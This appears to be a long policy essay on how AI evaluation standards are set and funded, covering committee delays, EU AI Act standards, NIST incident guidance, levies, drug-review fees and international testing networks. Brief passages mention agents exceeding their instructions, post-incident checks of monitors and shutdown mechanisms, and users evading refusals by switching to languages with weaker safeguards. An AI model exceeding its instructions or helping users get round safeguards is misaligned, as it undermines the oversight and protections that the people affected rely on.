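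In a committee, a firm gains by holding out for another month if the chance that the other firm gives in, multiplied by the extra $10 million from winning, exceeds the $1 million cost of delay. In equilibrium, each firm therefore gives in with a probability of about 10% a month. Agreement takes about five months on average, which costs each firm $5 million. Each firm wins half the time, so its average gain is $15 million before the cost of delay and $10 million after it, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

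Without a committee, both firms may commit to their own designs in the same month. Suppose this leaves them with two incompatible trials and no gain. In equilibrium, each firm commits with a probability of about 54% a month. At least one firm usually commits in the first month, but there is a 37% chance that both eventually commit at once, and the average gain is only about $9.2 million.

The numbers are invented, but they match the general result. Farrell and Saloner find that the committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and does better overall even when speed is valuable. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can also go ahead alone, does better still. AISI's Inspect software spread without a committee. If a committee later writes a standard for test software, it can start from something people already use.

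If the two designs are equally good, tossing a coin on the first day would give each firm an average of $15 million. The advantage of waiting is that a firm with a better design may hold out longer. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe find that either method can give the better result, and that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better.

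Narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's gains also shortens the wait. If the winner gained $17.5 million and the loser $12.5 million, the average wait would halve to two and a half months. NIST's requirement that the winning AES design be royalty-free probably had this effect.

### How commercial stakes slowed internet standards

In the waiting game, committees slow down as firms gain more from winning. Simcoe (2012) tested this prediction in *Standard Setting Committees* using the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers. The share of participants from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

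These figures come from Simcoe's 2010 draft of the article. He collected 3,521 proposals submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. For each committee, he measured the share of email addresses on its discussion list from .com or .net organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A committee with many company engineers may be slow only because its technology is complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe used the fact that the IETF also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards. They go through the same review, often in the same committee, but firms have little reason to fight over them. In simplified form, he estimated

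days to agreement = α·I + β·D + τ·(I × D) + other factors

where D is the commercial share in percentage points, and I is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document. β captures any delay that goes with commercial participation in both kinds of document, and τ captures the extra delay for standards alone.

Simcoe estimated τ at 7.8 days per percentage point. The IETF's commercial share rose by 30 percentage points in the 1990s, which therefore added 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or about eight months. The average standard took 774 days, compared with 595 for an unendorsed document. Standards from academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer, which Simcoe attributes to these authors being less able or less willing to make concessions.

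This is good evidence, because anything that slows both kinds of document equally can't explain the result. But it isn't an experiment. Authors could move a controversial proposal off the standards track, and about 40% of the proposals were never published, though Simcoe ran several checks for such problems. The result also may not apply equally to AI testing, because the IETF writes compatibility standards. Firms might fight less over a neutral way of measuring something, or more over an AI test that decides whose model can go on sale.

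### JTC 21 and the European delays

The largest attempt to write AI standards is in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, and leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards in 2023 and revised its request in 2025.

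The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that they would not be ready until 2026. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for agreement in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. In May 2025, JTC 21's meeting in Norway brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025).

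Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures. A small group of existing experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public comment stage went well, the standards bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

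The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. That was more than three years after the Commission's first request.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026)). The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) state that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. People who apply for jobs through AI screening systems will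 therefore wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

Tying a law to an unfinished standard can also make the waiting game worse. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost each firm $1 million. If the delay also postponed a legal duty that costs a firm $1.5 million a month, that firm would gain a net $500,000 for each month it prolonged the argument. There is no evidence that any member of JTC 21 did this, and complexity explains much of the delay, but legislators should avoid creating the incentive. The new dates don't depend on when the committee finishes, which helps as long as firms don't expect another postponement.

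In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform, with binding deadlines and more scope to use other standards bodies. It hopes to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026).

Even if JTC 21 completes all its planned standards, they will not cover how frontier developers should run an uplift trial. The Commission's request includes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight, but not tests for dangerous abilities in general-purpose models.

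### Process rules where no measurement exists

Many of the standards written so far are process standards, because committees can agree on paperwork more easily than on a measurement nobody has validated. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that follows it adopts policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. The standard does not set a test result that a model must achieve.

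Suppose one developer tests for biological risk with an 800-person uplift trial and another with a multiple-choice quiz. Both can document their procedure, review it every year and obtain a certificate. A hospital that sees the certificates learns that both firms are organised, but not whether either model is dangerous.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. EN 18286 covers the requirement instead, but it is also a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it turns legal requirements into practical processes that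 can be verified. An auditor can verify that a firm has a procedure for finding unsafe behaviour, but this alone doesn't show that the procedure works.

Process rules are still useful because a firm that keeps good records is easier to investigate after an accident and can adopt a better test when one appears. But lawmakers and customers may treat the certificate as evidence of safety and stop asking for the test. The ASME code could set a safe working pressure for boilers because engineers had already measured the strength of the plates.

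### Freezing a method too early

A committee can also make the opposite mistake and standardise a measurement before anyone knows its faults. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and withdrew its support 18 months later. If a committee had started turning the benchmark into a European standard at its release and taken the average six years, it would have published the standard in 2030.

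The usual remedy is to standardise the parts of a testing method that last. A standard for coding tests could require that reviewers check each task for hidden requirements, that models have no access to the answers, and that the report give a margin of error. The tasks would be kept in a separate collection, and its maintainers could replace them without a vote. Somebody would still have to pay the maintainers, and a committee of engineers on loan from their employers is unlikely to do so.

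### Guidance issued before a standard

Governments can publish useful guidance while a method is still immature. The US guidance on AI incidents, which didn't require consensus or a vote, came out in October 2026, five months after a NIST workshop on the subject. According to ExecutiveGov, it builds on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, and a task group in NIST's industry consortium gave feedback.

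Some of the ten practices are already close to test methods. As the National Law Review describes them, after an incident a developer should check that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. It should also verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. Other practices, such as scoring the severity of incidents, are more general.

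Under the guidance, an uninstructed action is an incident only if it is "significant", which developers may interpret differently. If two developers each record 40 occasions on which agents exceeded their instructions, one might call 4 of them significant and the other 20. Their published incident rates would differ fivefold even though their agents behaved identically. Firms could try several severity scales for a year or two, and a committee could then standardise the one that gives the most consistent results.

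Voluntary guidance may become a standard without a standards committee adopting it. The National Law Review expects these practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to shape contracts and insurers' questionnaires. That could give courts the definition of adequate care that a negligence rule needs. But it would also give considerable force to guidance that never went through the objections and replies of a full standards process.

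The "zero drafts" that NIST began piloting in 2025 are a step closer to formal standards. NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text and gives it to a private standards body, which can change it before seeking consensus. The subjects include documentation of models and datasets, and testing and evaluation, for which NIST published an outline in July 2025.

Funding a zero draft covers the initial drafting, when a useful but unprofitable standard is most likely to stall. It also gives the committee a text that no competitor wrote, which may make it easier for firms to give up their own versions. Firms may still disagree, though, and the funding doesn't cover revisions. A US Senate bill would authorise the centre at NIST to develop voluntary standards and performance benchmarks (FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*).

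### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology firms dominate European AI standard-setting and are pushing for weak rules. It drew on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in the field. The European Commission replied by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that industry has to play a central role because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

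Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's member list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a firm that pays someone to attend every meeting may achieve more than a charity whose volunteer attends every third one. However, an organisation that represents small businesses chairs the working group on the quality management and risk management standards.

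The EU gives four organisations grants totalling about €4.2 million a year to represent consumers, environmental groups, workers and small businesses. That money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to AI. On 27 November 2026, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and clients would cost almost nothing and would let both sides check their claims.

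### Charging for the text

Standards bodies often sell the standards they publish. For example, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a paid download. The price is small for a large developer, but it discourages students, journalists and small charities from checking what the standard requires.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had withheld them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law required the Commission to disclose the four standards.

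The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It thinks a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling would apply to EN 18286 but not to unfinished drafts or meeting minutes. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they will not see the earlier arguments that shaped it.

The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 would put harmonised standards in free online repositories. Gândul reports that about 3,650 of 27,000 European standards, or 14%, are harmonised. The standards bodies could lose more than 14% of their sales, because firms are especially likely to buy standards that help them comply with a law.

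If a standard is free to read, someone will have to replace the income from sales. Suppose a standards body spends €400,000 on meetings, editing and translation for one standard, and recovers it by selling 4,000 copies at €100 each. To replace that income, the body could raise its membership fees, but that would drive away small organisations, which committees already have too few of. It could charge certifiers, but they might then gain more say over the rules they apply. A government or foundation could instead pay the €400,000 on condition that the text is free to read.

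Public payment looks best for standards that have legal force. It costs less than it may seem because it would replace only the revenue from sales, which generally doesn't cover the experts, the most expensive part of the work. In the example of the crowded committee, the experts' employers spent $8 million on them.

### Is a method ready to be standardised?

The most useful check is to have several teams run the method on the same model. Suppose five laboratories each carry out the uplift trial with 400 volunteers per group, and find uplifts of 9, 14, 15, 17 and 25 percentage points. The standard deviation of these results is about 5.8 points. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions could then easily differ by up to

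1.96 × √2 × 5.8 ≈ 16 points

A rule that uplift must stay below five points would be meaningless, because passing would depend on which laboratory ran the trial. Chance differences between volunteers would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 3.4 points, so the laboratories are probably also running the trial differently. The committee should find out how their methods differ before it writes a standard.

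Other questions for a funder to ask:

- *Does the result predict anything outside the test?* If nobody has compared the harmless laboratory task with anything closer to the dangerous one, a standard would only make a doubtful number more official.
- *Can a developer improve its score without making the model safer?* Ask a skilled team to try before the committee votes.
- *Could a competent outsider run the test?* If it takes access that only the developer has, settle the access first.
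- *Who is waiting for the standard?* A regulator, insurer or large customer that has promised to use it will matter more than another round of comments.
- *Who will pay for the second edition?* Without an answer, the standard should carry an expiry date.
- *Would an experimental document do for now?* The IETF published one proposal for managing network congestion as an experiment, without endorsing it, and its ideas returned later as a candidate standard.

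## Deciding how much to spend and who should pay

To budget for each new edition of a test method and the research behind it, funders can ask what would break even, what a test result would change, or how much a whole country should spend on preventing disaster. Each approach depends on at least one number that nobody knows well.

### Breaking even

Suppose a government is considering spending $100 million a year on evaluation science to make a $100 billion accident less likely. The programme pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, because 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million. The table shows the cut that other budgets and losses would require, in percentage points:

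| Yearly budget | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $1 billion | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A supporter can justify almost any budget by assuming a large enough loss from an accident, and nobody can check afterwards whether the spending worked. If a programme halved the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, a century of records would most likely contain no accident with or without it.

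The break-even point is also the upper limit on the budget, and the best budget is usually well below it. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents.

A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Let E be the expected yearly loss without protection, and suppose that spending x leaves a fraction e^(−x/k) of it, where k is the amount that removes 63% of the loss. The total cost is

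E × e^(−x/k) + x

which is lowest at x = k × ln(E/k), as long as k is less than E. As a share of E, that is never more than 1/e, or 37%. With a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, E is $1 billion. If k is $100 million, the best budget is $230 million, although the programme would still roughly break even at $1 billion. If k is only $30 million, the best budget falls to about $105 million, because a little money does most of the work. If k is $1 billion or more, the best budget is zero.

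The 37% limit does not hold if spending achieves nothing until it passes a threshold. For example, a laboratory that costs $500 million and removes the whole $1 billion loss is worth building, although spending half that amount may achieve nothing.

### What a test result would change

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change a decision. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $2 billion of damage after release, and delaying the release to fix it would cost $150 million. Without a test, releasing costs $100 million on average (0.05 × $2 billion), so releasing is better than delaying.

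A test catches 90% of flawed models but also raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. It raises an alarm 14% of the time, and after an alarm the chance of a flaw is about 32%, so delay is clearly right. After a clean result the chance is about 0.6%, and release is right. The average cost is now

0.14 × $150 million + 0.005 × $2 billion = $31 million

The test therefore saves $69 million per release, and anyone who can buy it for less should do so.

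The same test is worth nothing if half of all such models are flawed. A clean result would still leave a 10% chance of a flaw, or $200 million of expected damage, so the developer should delay whatever the result. A test that catches 60% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 50% of sound ones is also worthless at the original 5% flaw rate, because even an alarm doesn't justify a delay. If developers would act on only one alarm in three, the original test is worth $23 million, so making them act on results could be a better investment than improving the test.

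This approach can also be used to value a shared method. If developers already have a test that catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound models, the better test adds about $33 million per release, or $330 million over ten releases. A firm that considers only its own next release would overlook most of that value.

France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, gives similar advice to testers with limited resources. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice as identifying whose decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, then starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is justified.

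The calculation's weak point is its inputs. Knowing that a test catches 90% of flaws requires trying it on models with known flaws, and for rare dangers there may be no such models. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a serious test may fix its model beforehand, in which case the test does some good without ever raising an alarm.

### Jones's model of existential risk

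Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a country should spend to keep AI from killing everyone. The model in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, chooses spending x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is income, u is the value people get from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts the future. The risk of extinction is

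δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove and α is how effective the money is. Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- The risk over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, the usual figure in US policy and about 180 times yearly consumption per person.
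- Future generations count for nothing.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of it | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of it | Zero |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said the right amount is at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

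These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income. Using years for both has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Optimal spending is then zero at the 1% baseline risk, and the 8.3% of GDP that Jones calculates for a 0.5% risk applies to a 5% risk instead. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

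For a $100 million programme, the effectiveness of the first dollars matters more than any of these percentages. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. Cutting it by one in 100 million would be worth $34 million, less than the programme costs, and no evaluation can measure risk precisely enough to distinguish the two effects.

Larger estimates often assume that the spending will be effective. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate AI risk entirely, even at the low risk estimates of a sceptic such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but this follows only if more spending would effectively reduce the risk.

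A philanthropist should also compare AI safety with other uses of the money. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude; Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's figures with an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending in 2024. A reader replied that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $100 million saves 20,000 lives, so a safety programme of the same size would have to cut the risk of death for each of the world's 8 billion people by 2.5 in a million to save as many. A government that already spends up to $10 million to save one of its citizens can justify the programme with a much smaller reduction in risk.

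For most decisions, the value of information is the best of the three guides, because a funder can at least ask a developer what it would do after a bad result. The other two are more useful for ruling out budgets. Past benefit-cost ratios, such as NIST's, are a poor guide to how large a new budget should be.

### Comparing the payers

| Source of money | Free-riding | Independence | Stability | Who bears the cost |
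|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | None within the country | Good, unless ministers control the results | A new government can cut it | Taxpayers, including people who never use AI |
| Levy on frontier developers | None among the firms it covers | Good, if a public body collects and spends it | Rises and falls with revenue | Developers and their customers |
| Testing fees | Firms that avoid testing pay nothing | Poor if the firm picks its tester | Rises and falls with the number of tests | Firms that submit models |
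| Philanthropy | Everyone relies on the donor | Depends on where the donor's wealth comes from | Grants last a few years | Donors |
| Prizes | Everyone relies on the sponsor | Good with neutral judges | One payment | The sponsor, and teams that lose |
| Purchase commitments | Everyone relies on the buyer, if the method is public | Good if the buyer is not a developer | Good until the contract ends | The buyer |

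General taxation suits work that benefits the whole public, such as tests for rare disasters. Its main drawback is crowding out. Philanthropy can move fastest and can support work that a government would find embarrassing, but it is a poor way to pay for ongoing maintenance.

### A levy of 0.1%

Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) cited one. At those rates, a 0.1% levy would raise

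0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year

That would cover the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks the American centre needs. Both figures are unaudited, and a run rate projects recent sales over a full year. If actual revenue were 20% lower, the levy would raise $108 million. A levy on the previous year's revenue would raise much less while the firms are growing this fast.

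The levy would cost customers little, adding at most about 20 cents to a $200 monthly AI subscription. Deciding which revenue counts is harder. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a levy on their total revenue would mostly tax advertising, while a levy on AI revenue would give them a reason to book AI sales as something else. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI developers use. Chip sales are easier to count, but the tax would also fall on universities and hospitals unless they were exempt.

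A revenue levy charges careful and careless developers the same amount if they have the same revenue. It raises money for shared work but does not reward caution, which should be left to liability or insurance.

### What happened when drug companies paid for drug reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a good precedent for making an industry fund its own regulator. Before the act, taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, puts the fee at $4.3 million for fiscal year 2025.

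In that year fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion cost of reviewing drugs, or 77%, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Several features of the scheme would be useful in AI testing:

- The FDA pools the fees, so no company pays its own reviewer.
- The law aims to raise 80% of the money from yearly charges on drugs already on sale and only 20% from applications.
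- The FDA can't spend the fees unless it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews ($288 million in 2025). This stops Congress from using the fees to replace all public funding.
- The FDA keeps a reserve, which the law sets at 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs.
- Small companies can get a waiver for their first application.

The average drug approval time fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws, with most of the effect before 1997.

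Faster approval could have reduced safety. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The comparison favours the fees, but the estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* notes that the method relies only on approval times, withdrawal times and sales.

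The deadlines that came with the fees seem to have done some harm. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Difficult cases may take longest and carry more risk, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. But Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in 2008 that drug safety might improve with less deadline pressure and steadier growth in the FDA's resources. An AI institute that accepts fees in return for a promise to finish every test within 30 days could have the same problem.

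Critics also said the law would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. The studies of approval times don't show whether the critics were right. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA will lose its power to collect them if Congress doesn't act by 30 September 2027, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's association. The industry's support for renewal so matters a great deal to the agency. A permanent levy would give developers less leverage.

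Drug companies pay review fees because they can't sell a new drug without approval. AI testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary, so a testing fee would penalise the developers that submit their models. Until testing is compulsory, a levy on every large developer is the better option.

### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize works when the sponsor can describe success but doesn't know who will achieve it. For instance, a foundation might offer $5 million for a method that finds at least four out of five flaws that researchers have planted in a set of models. If five teams enter and each has a 30% chance of succeeding, there is about an 83% chance that somebody wins. Each team's expected winnings are about $830,000, so a profit-seeking team would spend no more than that. Teams also pay their costs in advance, which favours large laboratories. Prestige can sometimes replace the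 money, as it did in NIST's encryption contest.

Purchase commitments help with the opposite problem, when a competent evaluator exists but is too unsure of future demand to hire staff. A government could promise to buy 20 evaluations a year for five years at $500,000 each, for a total of $50 million. The evaluator could use that promise to borrow money or recruit staff. The contract should specify what the evaluator must find out, but not which test to use. Otherwise the government could still be buying an outdated test in the fifth year.

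### Why states pay for methods that others can copy

Free-riding also happens between countries. Suppose a test method costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to Britain and $2 million to each of 30 other countries. Britain will pay for it, and the others will get $60 million of value for free. But Britain won't spend another $10 million on an improvement worth $6 million to itself and $1 million to each of the others, although the total benefit would be $36 million.

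Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for states that will supply a public good whatever others do, because they have the resources and stand to gain enough from it. They warn that when great powers act alone, rivals may race harder and undo some of the benefit.

States also get benefits from having their own institute that they can't get from published research. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Ministers in other countries had to wait six days for its published findings, and a published report leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. Germany's National Security Council decided in June to create its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other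 Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) explains that the issue had drawn wide attention there because of fears that criminals could use Mythos to attack the country's financial system. Four German cities are competing to host the institute, so local jobs and prestige are also reasons to fund a global public good.

NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, was formed in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became its coordinator after a meeting in San Diego, where the network took its present name (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*).

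The network has run three joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Joint work makes particular sense for this kind of test because, if a model refuses a request in English, the user can try again in a language where its safeguards are weaker. Each country can contribute speakers that the others would struggle to find.

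The third test, in July 2025, looked at AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also from the Australian department. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI does not name the United States among the participants, but the United States can read the published results like anyone else.

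In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Members also published their own papers. Canada's paper argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding weapons-related data and successful attacks on safeguards. Singapore's paper explains how to test a complete product instead of the model alone.

So far, members have mostly shared procedures, results and staff time. Sharing these is easier to agree on than sharing money, and it cuts duplication, but it doesn't make anyone pay for the improvement that Britain turned down in the example. Agreements between pairs of countries may go further. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that Britain and Australia will do joint research and exchange staff. A country that can't afford a full institute could lend two specialists to AISI,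 and they would return knowing how to use AISI's methods.

### Whether to wait

Some people would rather not pay for tests yet, because they expect new models to make them obsolete within months. For example, a test that cost $10 million and gave $2 million of benefit a month would be worth buying only if it stayed useful for more than five months. Waiting could also make tests cheaper, since AI tools already help to find faulty questions and may soon help to write good ones.

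The argument holds for stockpiling tests for models that don't exist yet, but it is weaker for tests that would inform a decision now. The test in the release example saves $69 million on a single release, so it is worth its $10 million price even if it is useless the next day. Waiting a year to buy it for $5 million would save $5 million but leave a year of releases without it.

Part of the money also buys things that last, such as software, trained staff and knowledge of how earlier tests failed. If those make up 40% of the cost of a $10 million test, its replacement costs $6 million, while a funder who waited would still pay the full $10 million for its first test. Experienced staff are probably the hardest of these to get quickly. A funder who is unsure could commit to salaries and software for five years, and to test questions for only a few months at a time.
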